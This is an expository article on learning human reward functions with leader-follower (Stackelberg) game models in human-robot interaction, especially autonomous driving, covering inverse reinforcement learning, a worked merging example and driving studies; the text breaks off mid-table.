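# Learning human objectives with leader-follower (Stackelberg) games in human-robot interaction, and the problem of roles fixed in advance

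## Background: reward learning, leader-follower games and roles

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working or moving near people, such as cars in mixed traffic, robot arms that hand over cups, and drones crossing a room where somebody is walking. Such a machine needs to predict what the person will do next, which often depends on what the machine does. One way to do this is to assume that people have objectives and to estimate those objectives from their behaviour. Researchers represent a person's objective as a reward function, a numerical score that the person is assumed to maximise.

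Much of this research treats the interaction as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a course of action while anticipating how the other agent will respond, and the follower then responds as well as it can. Many methods assign these roles before looking at any data, usually with the robot as leader, and then learn the person's reward under that assumption. But people's behaviour reflects both what they value and how they reason about the robot, so a method that assigns the wrong roles can infer the wrong reward.

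### Estimating a reward from behaviour

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) explains why a robot on a highway cannot do without a reward function and simply copy what people have done before. The traffic is different each time, so a recorded trajectory soon stops fitting the situation. Writing the reward by hand is also difficult, because a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights.

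A learned reward function carries over to new situations because a computer can work out which behaviour would score well in them. For a robot among people, the main benefit is being able to predict what they will do. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, describe an autopilot that has to work out what type of driver it has just met. If the autopilot has a good estimate of how much that driver dislikes a small gap, it can predict how the driver will react to a merge it has never tried near them.

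Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was motivated by two uses, teaching a machine a skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which discusses the method alongside economists' models of choice, gives the same two motivations and counts self-driving vehicles among the method's successes. Human-robot interaction relies on the second use, because the robot has its own reward and needs the human's only to predict what the human will do.

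The usual form of the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r_H = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = w · φ

Each feature φ measures something about the situation, and its reward weight w is how much the person cares about it. The designer picks the features and the algorithm finds the weights. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) used five features for driving: distance to the road's edge, distance to the middle of the lane, the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit, heading relative to the road, and closeness to the other car. The closeness feature is a bell-shaped function stretched along the other car's direction of travel, so being just in front of that car counts for more than being the same distance to its side. The total reward R_H is the sum of r_H over the time steps of a trajectory.

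Behaviour alone does not determine the weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good and any demonstration counts as optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. One remedy is to look for weights under which the demonstrations score higher than every alternative by a clear margin. This works badly when the demonstrator makes mistakes, or when the features miss something the demonstrator cared about, because there may then be no weights that produce such a margin.

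Ziebart and colleagues took a probabilistic route instead, and most of the work on interaction has followed them. Among all the probability distributions that reproduce the demonstrators' average feature totals, they chose the one that commits itself to nothing further (the one with maximum entropy). The result is the noisily optimal model of a person:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions turns it into a probability. An "action" can be a single movement or a whole trajectory. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, call β the person's rationality. As β approaches zero, the person appears to choose uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit, the person becomes a perfect optimiser. An action that scores one point more than another is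 e^β times as likely. If there are only two options, one point apart, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

β also decides how much a learner makes of a single odd choice. With a high β, one poor-looking action is strong evidence against any weights that make it look poor. With a low β the learner can put it down to noise. The data cannot separate β from the overall size of the weights, since doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were. The formulas of Ziebart and colleagues and of Sadigh therefore have no separate β, and the size of the weights does its work.

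The learning algorithm finds the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. It changes each weight in proportion to the demonstrators' total for that feature minus the total that the current weights predict. If drivers covered more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Fitting stops when the two totals are equal for every feature.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and tested the learned weights on 7,403 held-out trips. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, against 72% for a model that always picks the fastest route. The learned model matched at least nine-tenths of the real route on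 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest-route model. The weights therefore captured something about taxi drivers that travel time does not, though the predictions were still noticeably wrong on nearly half of the trips.

An algorithm can match a person's behaviour without finding the true weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm performs about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, but they note that it may never recover that reward. This hardly matters for a machine that only has to imitate. It matters more for a robot that predicts how a person will react to an unfamiliar manoeuvre, because two sets of weights that fit all past behaviour equally well can give different predictions for the new case. Observing people in varied conditions helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned across several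 environments transfers to new ones, even if it remains partly undetermined, provided that no environment's dynamics are a weighted combination of the others'.

### When the best action depends on someone else

A road network does not react to a taxi driver's choice of route, but other drivers do react to a driver who is merging. In Sadigh's model, the human's reward depends on the robot's controls through the closeness feature, so computing what the human would do requires an assumption about what the human expects the robot to do. Inverse reinforcement learning does not provide this assumption by itself, but game theory offers several options.

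All of them start from the best response, the action that maximises an agent's reward when the other agent's action is taken as given. If h is the human's action and r the robot's, the human's best response is a function of r:

h*(r) = the h that maximises R_H(h, r)

The robot has a best response r*(h) defined in the same way.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither agent gains by changing its own action alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, built the theory on the assumption that each participant acts independently and without coalitions. The players' knowledge is symmetric. In *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, Cruz (1975) assumes that every player knows every player's cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). Neither agent sees the other's choice in advance, so each must infer it.

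At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks the action that is best given how the follower will react. A leading robot chooses r to maximise R_R(r, h*(r)), and the human then plays h*(r). According to Cruz, the leader knows the follower's cost function, while the follower may not know the leader's and needs to know only what the leader is going to do. This explains much of the model's appeal for reward learning, because a leading robot lacks only the human's reward, which inverse reinforcement learning can estimate. If the human leads instead, the model assumes that the person already knows what the robot is optimising, but Sadigh observes that people do not know exactly what engineers have programmed a robot to pursue.

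The idea comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described a market in which a leading firm moves first and its rival responds. His 1934 book is available in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). Control engineers took up the idea in 1972 and 1973, according to Basar and Olsder (1980), and extended it from single choices to systems that change over time.

That extension also raises the question of whether agents can revise their choices as they go. In open-loop play, each agent fixes a whole trajectory at the start, as if two drivers chose their speeds for the next five seconds and could not react to anything that happened in that time. In feedback play, each agent fixes a rule that chooses an action based on the current situation, so it can respond to surprises. Cruz notes that open-loop and feedback play generally lead to different costs, even at a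 Nash equilibrium.

The difference between open-loop and feedback play matters more for the leader. An open-loop leader's plan works because the follower adjusts to it, but once the follower has adjusted, the leader may do better with a new plan. The follower has no reason to change its response as long as the leader keeps to the announced plan. Feedback versions of the game avoid this problem by having the leader choose again at every step, before the follower does. In the version described by Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), the follower knows the current state, the time and the control the leader has just chosen, while the leader knows only the state and the time. However, the leader is then not guaranteed to do better than in ordinary Nash play. They cite a 1973 example by Simaan and Cruz in which a leader who leads step by step does no better.

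Robots that plan around people often combine open-loop planning with feedback. Sadigh's planner computes a complete trajectory over a short horizon, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the cars' new positions. The model of the interaction inside each plan is open-loop, but replanning lets the robot react to what it sees.

### One merging game, three outcomes

A small invented game shows how much the role matters. Two cars approach a merge, the human at speed h and the robot at speed r, in units where each would choose speed 1 on an empty road. Their rewards are:

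R_H = −(h − 1)² − w·h·r

R_R = −(r − 1)² − v·h·r

The squared term penalises an agent for departing from its preferred speed. The product term grows when both cars go fast, and roughly represents the danger of their arriving together. Let w = 1 and v = 0.5, so that this danger has twice as much weight for the human as for the robot.

Setting the slope of each reward to zero gives the best responses. For the human, −2(h − 1) − r = 0, so h = 1 − r/2. For the robot, −2(r − 1) − 0.5h = 0, so r = 1 − h/4. Each slows down when the other speeds up, and the human slows down more.

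At the Nash equilibrium, both equations hold. Substituting the robot's equation into the human's gives h = 1 − ½(1 − h/4) = ½ + h/8, so h = 4/7 ≈ 0.571 and r = 1 − h/4 = 6/7 ≈ 0.857.

If the robot leads, it puts the human's best response into its own reward before choosing:

R_R = −(r − 1)² − 0.5·r·(1 − r/2) = −0.75r² + 1.5r − 1

The slope, −1.5r + 1.5, is zero at r = 1. The human responds with h = 1 − ½ = 0.5.

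If the human leads, the same step with the robot's best response gives:

R_H = −(h − 1)² − h·(1 − h/4) = −0.75h² + h − 1

The slope, −1.5h + 1, is zero at h = 2/3 ≈ 0.667, and the robot responds with r = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.833.

| Roles | h | r | Human's reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.750 | −0.250 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.571 | 0.857 | −0.673 | −0.265 |
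| Human leads | 0.667 | 0.833 | −0.667 | −0.306 |

The two agents' preferences are the same in every row, but the human moves a third faster when leading than when following. Inferring w from the human's speed therefore requires first knowing whether the human is leading or following.

The leader goes faster because the follower slows down in response. At the Nash point, r is already the best reply to h, so a slight increase in r barely lowers the robot's payoff directly. But it makes the human slow down by half as much, which lowers the danger term. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that, for a broad class of games, committing first gives the leader payoffs at least as high as at a Nash equilibrium. In the table, each agent likewise does slightly better as leader than at the Nash point, and worse as follower.

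Real people do not hit these speeds exactly, so a learner needs to model them as noisily optimal. Tian and colleagues write a separate likelihood for each role. A following human chooses with probability proportional to exp(β·R_H(h, r)), with the robot's action r held fixed. A leading human chooses with probability proportional to exp(β·R_H(h, r*(h))), where r*(h) is the robot's reply. In the merging game both likelihoods are bell curves. The follower's is centred on 1 − r/2, so it shifts when the robot changes speed, while the leader's is centred on 2/3 whatever the robot does. At β = 50 their standard deviations are 0.10 and about 0.12, respectively. If the robot drives at r = 1, a human speed of 0.6 would be plausible for either role.

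### What "leading" can mean

Ordinary language runs together three things that the models keep apart: moving first in time, committing first, and anticipating the other's reaction.

Moving first need not influence the other player. A car that speeds up first but is hidden behind a lorry has no effect on a driver who cannot see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes removes the first mover's advantage altogether. This would be a problem for robots, whose movements people always see imperfectly. But van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that the result depends on forbidding the players to randomise. If they can randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the leader-follower outcome when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*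 reports an experiment that varied the quality of the second mover's signal across four versions of a similar game, and it found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A little noise is therefore probably tolerable, but leader-follower models still assume that the follower observes the leader's move.

Committing first means binding oneself to a course that the other side can treat as settled. The leader does not have to move early; a known policy of never giving way is enough. The merging game shows why the binding matters. When the robot leads, it drives at r = 1 and the human slows to 0.5. But the robot's best response to 0.5 is 0.875, so a robot that was free to reconsider would slow down, and a human who expected this would not have slowed so far.

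The leader accounts for the other agent's best response when choosing its own action, as the robot did when it replaced h with 1 − r/2, whereas the follower takes the other's action as fixed. Leader-follower models of human-robot interaction use "leader" in this sense, which does not depend on who acts first. Sadigh assumes that human and robot apply their controls simultaneously at every time step. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, say that humans and robots also act simultaneously in real encounters, and treat the division into turns as something the model imposes.

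People's anticipation of a robot can also change while the robot's model of them stays the same. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times each, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. In every meeting, the car chose its actions by solving a leader-follower game with itself as leader and the human as follower, with the objective of making the human slow down. At first people tended to yield. By the end they passed the car more often and drove farther, although the change at the roundabout was not statistically significant among the online participants. The simulator drivers had practised alone until they reached expert-level scores, which makes it less likely that they had merely become better at driving. Sagheb and colleagues explain the change by saying that people had learned to anticipate the car.

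## The human as follower: learning a reward from responses to the robot

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, proposed a leader-follower model to make autonomous cars less timid. Such cars usually predicted where other drivers would go, treated those paths as fixed, and stayed out of the way. At a busy merge, such a car has to wait until somebody leaves a gap. But drivers often make a gap when they see another car edging towards them, and a robot that can predict this reaction can take it into account when planning.

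The merging game from the previous section illustrates the difference. If the robot assumes the human will hold a speed of 1 whatever happens, its best choice is r = 1 − ¼ = 0.75. If it knows the human will slow down in response, it drives at r = 1.

### From a game to a best response

Sadigh starts from a more general game. The human and the robot each control one car, and each can see the position and speed of both cars. Neither knows the weights in the other's reward, so each would have to infer what the other wants while driving, knowing that the other is doing the same.

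Sadigh gives two reasons for not solving this game. First, solving it takes a prohibitive amount of computation even when the states and actions are discrete, and Sadigh knew of no method for continuous steering and acceleration. Second, a solution would be a pair of strategies in Nash equilibrium, but people do not work out equilibria in everyday tasks, and it is unclear which equilibrium to pick if there are several.

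Three assumptions make the problem manageable. The robot learns the person's weights beforehand from recorded driving and treats them as correct while it plans. It plans only a short way ahead. The person chooses the best response to the robot's trajectory without trying to change that trajectory.

To explain how the person knows the robot's trajectory, Sadigh first supposes that people watch what the robot has done so far, extrapolate it over the next few moments, and respond to the extrapolation. Sadigh then replaces the extrapolation with the robot's actual plan, on the grounds that the two will be close over a short horizon. This replacement makes the robot a leader. If people only extrapolated, a lane change that the robot had planned but not begun could not affect them yet. After the replacement, the modelled human starts reacting to the lane change at the first step of the plan.

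Control engineers call the result an underactuated system, meaning one with fewer controls than moving parts. The robot steers its own car directly and can move the human's car only through the human's reactions. Sadigh expects the model to work badly in adversarial situations but well enough in day-to-day tasks.

### Planning through the person's reaction

In the planner, h and r stand for whole sequences of controls instead of single speeds. With ten time steps, each is a list of twenty numbers, ten for steering and ten for acceleration. The robot still maximises R_R(r, h*(r)), but finding h*(r) also requires a maximisation, so the robot has to work out the human's best response to a plan before it can score that plan.

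There are far too many plans to try them all. Instead, the robot starts with one and improves it by following the slope of its reward. A small change in r affects the reward in two ways:

dR_R/dr = ∂R_R/∂r + (∂R_R/∂h) · (dh*/dr)

The first term is the direct effect of the robot's own driving. The second is its effect through the human's response. This term contains dh*/dr, the change in the human's best response when the robot's plan changes slightly, and there is no ready formula for it. The robot could estimate dh*/dr by slightly changing each of the twenty numbers, one at a time, and solving the human's problem again after each change, but that would be slow. Sadigh uses implicit differentiation instead.

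At the human's best response, R_H is at the top of a hill, so its slope in h is zero:

∂R_H/∂h = 0 at h = h*(r)

This remains true when r changes, because the human moves to the new top. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as r varies, and differentiating it with respect to r gives:

(∂²R_H/∂h²) · (dh*/dr) + ∂²R_H/∂h∂r = 0

Rearranging gives the missing derivative:

dh*/dr = −(∂²R_H/∂h²)⁻¹ · (∂²R_H/∂h∂r)

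The first factor depends on how sharply the human's reward falls around the best response. The second is how much a change in the robot's plan changes the slope of that reward. When people strongly prefer one course, their reward falls sharply around it, and the robot can hardly change what they do. If the robot's plan and the human's response are each lists of twenty numbers, both factors are 20-by-20 matrices, and the robot can compute them without solving the human's problem again.

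In the merging game with w = 1, the second derivative of R_H in h is −2 and the mixed derivative is −1. The formula gives dh*/dr = −½, so the human slows down by half of any increase in r, as before. If the robot starts from the cautious plan r = 0.75, the human's best response is 0.625. The direct term of the slope and the term that comes through the human's response are then both 0.1875, so half of the robot's incentive to speed up comes from the prospect that the human will yield. A robot that follows the slope upwards stops at r = 1, where the two terms cancel.

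The derivation assumes that R_H is smooth and that the best response is not at a limit, such as the car's maximum braking. If a driver is equally happy to brake and fall in behind or to accelerate past, a tiny change in the robot's plan can switch the driver's choice, and the derivative on either side does not capture that jump. The search is also local, so the robot finds only the best plan near its starting guess.

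Replanning after every step partly makes up for this, but each new plan uses the same weights and the same assumption about roles. If a driver does not brake as predicted, the robot still predicts that the driver will brake, only a moment later.

### Fitting the weights with the other car's trajectory given

The planner needs R_H, which Sadigh estimates from demonstrations with the noisily optimal model. If the human drove h while the other car drove r, the probability of the human's trajectory under weights w is:

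P(h | r, w) = exp(R_H(h, r)) / ∫ exp(R_H(h′, r)) dh′

The integral runs over every trajectory h′ that the human could have driven. The other car's trajectory r is copied from the recording and is the same in the numerator and denominator. The fit does not model why the other car drove as it did or whether the human influenced it.

The integral has no exact solution for real driving. Sadigh uses Levine and Koltun's 2012 method, which approximates the reward around each demonstration by a quadratic so that the integral can be solved. Weights score well if they put the demonstrated trajectory near the top of a sharp peak in the reward. A local peak is enough, so the demonstrator only needs to have driven better than the nearby alternatives.

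In the merging game, a following human's best response is h = 1 − w·r/2, so the most likely weight after a single observation is w = 2(1 − h)/r. A human who drives at 0.6 while the robot drives at 0.8 gives w = 1, and so does a human who drives at 0.5 while the robot drives at 1. Because the formula divides by r, a small variation in h changes the estimate a lot when r is small. A robot therefore learns little about people it hardly affects, which is one reason to choose actions that provoke an informative reaction.

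Sadigh collected the demonstrations from one driver, who shared a simulated road with several autonomous cars. Those cars followed precomputed routes, so the driver could not influence them. This made the follower assumption nearly true while the robot was learning, although the driver still had to guess the routes. The robot that later used the weights did react to people, but the demonstrations could not show whether people would try to influence a car that responds to them. That robot also used this one driver's weights to model everyone.

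### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the robot's reward resembled the learned human reward, so the robot avoided collisions and tried to make progress. In the other conditions, Sadigh added a reward term for some effect on the human. The optimisation produced the manoeuvres described below without anyone programming them.

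| Effect added to the robot's reward | What the robot did | Drivers' behaviour compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives slowly | Moved in front of the human | Lower squared speed: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Human moves left, or moves right | Blocked two lanes, leaving the third free | Shifted the intended way: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Human crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

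All three effects went in the direction the robot had planned, but the drivers did not exactly match the simulated human in its planner. In the first situation, for example, they clearly slowed down but did not follow the speed profile the model predicted.

The study is good evidence that a robot can use this model to change what drivers do, but weaker evidence that drivers reason as the model assumes. Almost any theory of driving, including one in which drivers treat other cars as moving obstacles, predicts that people brake when a car moves in front of them. The control robot had no reason to get in anyone's way, so the study mostly compares being obstructed with not being obstructed. Distinguishing the follower model from its rivals would require situations in which they predict different reactions. Sadigh also lists as limitations the simple simulator, the restriction to a single human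 driver and the differences between drivers.

### Both drivers fitted as followers

Recordings of human drivers interacting with each other in ordinary traffic are much easier to get than recordings of people interacting with robots. In *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) used 134 merges from the public NGSIM dataset, filmed from buildings near Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. In each merge, one driver joins from the ramp while another stays in the lane.

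They learned separate rewards for the merging driver and the lane-keeping driver. When they fitted the merging driver's reward, they took the lane-keeping driver's future trajectory as known, and vice versa. The rewards also use different features because the lane-keeping driver has right of way. Only a driver who merges in front has a courtesy feature, which measures how much worse off the merge leaves the driver behind.

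The method also deals with the jumps that implicit differentiation misses. A merging driver first decides whether to go in front or behind, and a lane-keeping driver whether to yield or pass. The details of the trajectory come afterwards:

P(trajectory) = Σ P(manoeuvre) × P(trajectory | manoeuvre)

Sun and colleagues fitted four rewards for trajectories, one per manoeuvre, and then fitted weights for the choice between manoeuvres. That choice depends partly on the reward of each manoeuvre's best trajectory. The separate rewards allow for a driver who cares more about comfort when merging behind and more about speed when merging in front.

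They trained on 80 merges and tested on the other 54. They scored the predicted manoeuvres by adding up three kinds of error: too little probability on what the driver really did, false alarms about aggressive manoeuvres, and missed dangerous ones. The new method's total error was 0.205, against 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for a hidden Markov model (a standard statistical model of sequences). Its advantage came entirely from the last two kinds of error, since it did worst on the first, at 0.112 against 0.056 and 0.070. On the 20 trajectories they checked in detail, the predicted path was on average 0.62 metres from the real one.

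Both drivers in each merge are followers here, so the procedure works if the recorded drivers were close to a Nash equilibrium. In the merging game, the Nash speeds are h = 4/7 and r = 6/7. From these speeds, the follower's formula recovers the correct weight, w = 2(1 − 4/7)/(6/7) = 1, and the matching formula for the other car does too, v = 2(1 − 6/7)/(4/7) = 0.5. If one of the drivers had been leading, the formula would still return a value for that driver, but that value would be incorrect.

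The other car's recorded trajectory, when used as an input, can also reveal part of what the model is supposed to predict. The lane-keeping driver may have braked after two seconds because the merging driver had already pushed in. The problem is smaller for an autonomous car predicting how people would react to its own plan, since it can choose the plan before anyone has reacted.

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) fitted two rewards to 153 lane changes from the same stretch of road, again with the other car's trajectory given. The first used four ordinary kinds of feature (speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and distance to other cars), and the second added courtesy. On 53 held-out lane changes, the reward with courtesy produced trajectories that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

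Adding that one feature changed the other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell about a hundredfold, and the weight on avoiding jerky movement rose by about as much. Both sets of weights came from the same drivers on the same days, so it is hard to treat either as a measurement of how much these people cared about speed, even if the second set predicts better.

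### What the model has going for it

The follower model replaces a game that nobody could solve with a calculation that runs close to real time. It also lets the robot take actions it would not attempt if it treated people as moving obstacles. On a poster about the 2016 work, Sadigh and colleagues contrast a car that merges ahead, expecting the human to brake, with one that treats the human as an obstacle and merges behind. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first approach is more efficient. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that it leads to safer behaviour in many settings.

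The assumption that the human follows is also most plausible in brief encounters. Two cars on a motorway may affect each other for a few seconds and never meet again. In that time the human can see roughly where the robot is heading, but has little chance to learn how it responds to pressure, and so has no good basis for trying to lead it. The human does not need to optimise consciously, as long as their reactions resemble a best response closely enough for the robot to predict them.

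But the assertiveness comes from the same assumption. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* observes that as planners got better at using game theory, cars went from too conservative to too aggressive, cutting people off or inching forward at intersections to go first. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) attributes this to the model's assumption that the human driver treats the robot's future trajectory as immutable and either observes it or predicts it exactly. That is hardly realistic except over very short horizons. A robot that relies on this assumption may enter a gap that will exist only if the other driver brakes.

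The merging game gives a rough estimate of how confident the robot should be in its prediction of the human's response before it leads. If the human responds as predicted, the leading robot (r = 1) receives −0.25 and the cautious one (r = 0.75) receives −0.297. If the human ignores the robot and stays at speed 1, the leading robot receives −0.5 and the cautious one −0.4375. Leading has the higher expected reward only if the human responds as predicted more than 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. The game does not include collisions, and with a large penalty for them the robot would need to be much more certain.

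*Courteous Autonomous Cars* keeps the follower model but changes the robot's reward. The new reward penalizes the robot whenever its plan leaves the human worse off than in some alternative situation, but gives no bonus for leaving the human better off. In simulation, a courteous robot left a wider gap when merging in front of a human, or merged behind if the human was going slightly faster. The robot's behavior depends heavily on the alternative used. In one example, a human is waiting to turn right as the robot approaches from the left. The robot gives way if the alternative is a road without the robot, but goes first if the alternative is the robot carrying on as before.

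This makes the robot more considerate but does not improve its predictions. A courteous robot still calculates the inconvenience from the reaction it expects, and it still expects the human to react as a follower.

### Meeting the same car again and again

The 2016 study measured whether people respond to a leading robot, and Sagheb and colleagues tested whether they keep responding over 36 meetings with the same kind of robot. People yielded less as the meetings went on, and the details help identify which part of the model failed.

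The robot and the human had almost directly opposed goals. The robot's reward was the negative of the human's speed, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. In the robot's model, the human's reward was the human's speed, with penalties for leaving the road and a penalty of 100 for a collision. This reward matched the score on the participants' screens. The model predicted that people would give way because their collision penalty was ten times the robot's. The online participants watched an animation of how each encounter began and then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. The other participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

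The change was significant in all three road layouts for the people in the simulator. The online participants' behaviour changed less at the roundabout, which may be because they already rarely yielded there, perhaps thinking they had right of way.

One objection is that Sadigh had already warned against using the model in adversarial situations, and a robot whose purpose is to slow people down is close to one. This has some merit, since people have more reason to resist a car that is obstructing them than one that needs to reach an exit. But the model did well in the first situation in Sadigh's own study, which also rewarded the robot for slowing the human down. The main difference is how often each person met the robot with the same purpose and could work out that purpose.

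The follower model assumes that people know the robot's trajectory, so practice should have made the participants better followers and the robot's predictions more accurate. Instead, they yielded less with practice, which suggests that some of them had stopped treating the trajectory as fixed. A driver who has learned that the robot also avoids collisions can keep going and leave the robot to avoid the collision, as a leader would. Or the participants may just have found better ways around the robot, such as passing on the other side, that the robot's model of their best response had missed. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

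A second experiment by the same group points towards the first. Eleven people carried blocks back and forth across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone planned as a leader and tried to go first, but it always backed off once the person came within a certain distance. Participants seemed to work this out, and insisted on going first more often as they got used to the drone. The drone spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

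Sagheb and colleagues also tested a drone that switched at random between backing off early and backing off late, to keep people uncertain about how strongly it prioritized avoiding a collision. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time reversing (p < 0.001). Removing the predictable rule restored much of the drone's influence, which fits the idea that people had learned the rule and were exploiting it.

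Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, turned this into a general model. In their model, the human has a current strategy, such as driving defensively, and a set of rules for changing it in response to the robot. The rules can also change with experience. The leader-follower model is the special case in which the human sees the robot's next moves in advance and has no rules that could change.

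The researchers first tested the idea on simulated drivers who start as followers. If the robot cuts in front of such a driver in more than three of six consecutive meetings, the driver begins to lead, and goes back to following after a crash. Over 100 meetings, a robot that allowed for this switch had fewer collisions and slowed the drivers down more than a robot that always expected followers. This is not surprising, because the researchers had built the same switch into the drivers and the robot's model of them. The result does show how badly a robot that assumes fixed roles can do if people behave this way.

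In the more informative test, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the robot, 30 times each on a highway and at an intersection. One version always treated the person as a follower, one did the same but added random noise to its movements, and one used the new model. All three influenced people at first. By the end, participants had learned to avoid being influenced by the first two, but the third still slowed them down on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. On average across all meetings, people made less progress against the third robot than against either of the others (p < 0.001 in both settings). The statistical tests appear to treat each of the 600 meetings per setting as a separate observation, although they came from only 20 people, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

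Participants also rated the third robot as harder to predict than the other two, and felt that they had to change their own driving more. The noisy robot's random movements had also made it unpredictable, but people still learned to get around it. Randomness was apparently not enough to keep people in the follower's role, and the third robot, which did keep them there, had a model of how they might leave it.

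## Robot actions chosen to reveal the human's reward

A robot learns little about people it hardly affects, so it can learn more by making a move that careful and careless drivers would respond to differently. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that looks for such moves. The planner keeps the follower model, but it starts with several candidate rewards and infers during the encounter which one fits the driver best, rather than applying one driver's weights to everybody.

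### A belief over driver types

The robot has a short list of driver types, each with its own reward function, and a belief b that gives each type a probability. It can see the human's car but not the human's type. Whenever the human takes an action h, the robot updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b_new(type) ∝ b_old(type) × P(h | r, type)

The last factor is the noisily optimal model of a follower, with that type's reward.

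In the merging game, suppose an attentive driver has w = 1 and a distracted driver has w = 0.2, with β = 50 for both. The attentive driver's most likely speed is 1 − r/2 and the distracted driver's is 1 − r/10, a difference of 0.4r. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the robot moves slowly, at r = 0.25, the two predictions are one standard deviation apart, and a driver who goes at exactly the speed predicted for an attentive driver raises the robot's belief that the driver is attentive from 50% to 62%. At r = 1 the predictions are four standard deviations apart, and the belief rises from 50% to 99.97%.

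To make a planner seek out such moves, Sadigh and colleagues measure the robot's uncertainty by the entropy of its belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(type) log b(type)

Entropy is zero when the robot is certain and highest when all types are equally likely. With two types at 50% each and logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit. The robot's reward at each step is the drop in entropy plus its ordinary reward for driving:

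r_R = H(b_now) − H(b_next) + λ · r_goal

With a small λ the robot mostly experiments, and with a large λ it mostly gets on with its journey. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by trial. (In the thesis, Sadigh multiplies the entropy term by λ instead, so there a larger λ means more probing.)

A planner that could account for every way its belief might change would need no bonus for information, because it would probe exactly when the value of the knowledge outweighed the drawbacks of probing. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Nobody can solve it exactly for two cars in real time, so earlier methods planned with their current estimate and learned from whatever they happened to observe. Sadigh and colleagues claim only to estimate the driver's type better than those methods, not to solve the full problem better.

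To score a possible plan, the planner computes each type's best response, the belief that response would produce, and the entropy of that belief. It then averages the entropies, weighting each type by its current probability. The planner improves the plan using the gradient of this score, which requires one implicit differentiation per type. It then carries out the plan's first step and updates its belief from what the human does. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) still uses entropy-based probing, applying it to a belief about what drivers intend and how they might carry it out.

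### Nudging, braking and inching forward

Sadigh and colleagues used two types of driver, attentive and distracted. They learned the attentive driver's reward from demonstrations in a simulator, then lowered the collision-avoidance weights by hand to get the distracted driver's reward. The modelled distracted driver therefore sees the robot but cares less about hitting it. A real driver looking at a phone may not notice the robot at all, but the model predicts much the same behaviour.

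They compared the active robot with a passive one, which only avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever it saw. The passive robot kept to its lane or waited at the intersection. The active robot found these probes by itself:

| Situation | Active robot's probe | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | Robot's adjustment for distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring lanes on a highway | Nudges into the human's lane | Slows down or speeds up to get clear | May keep the same speed and get closer | Moves back into its own lane |
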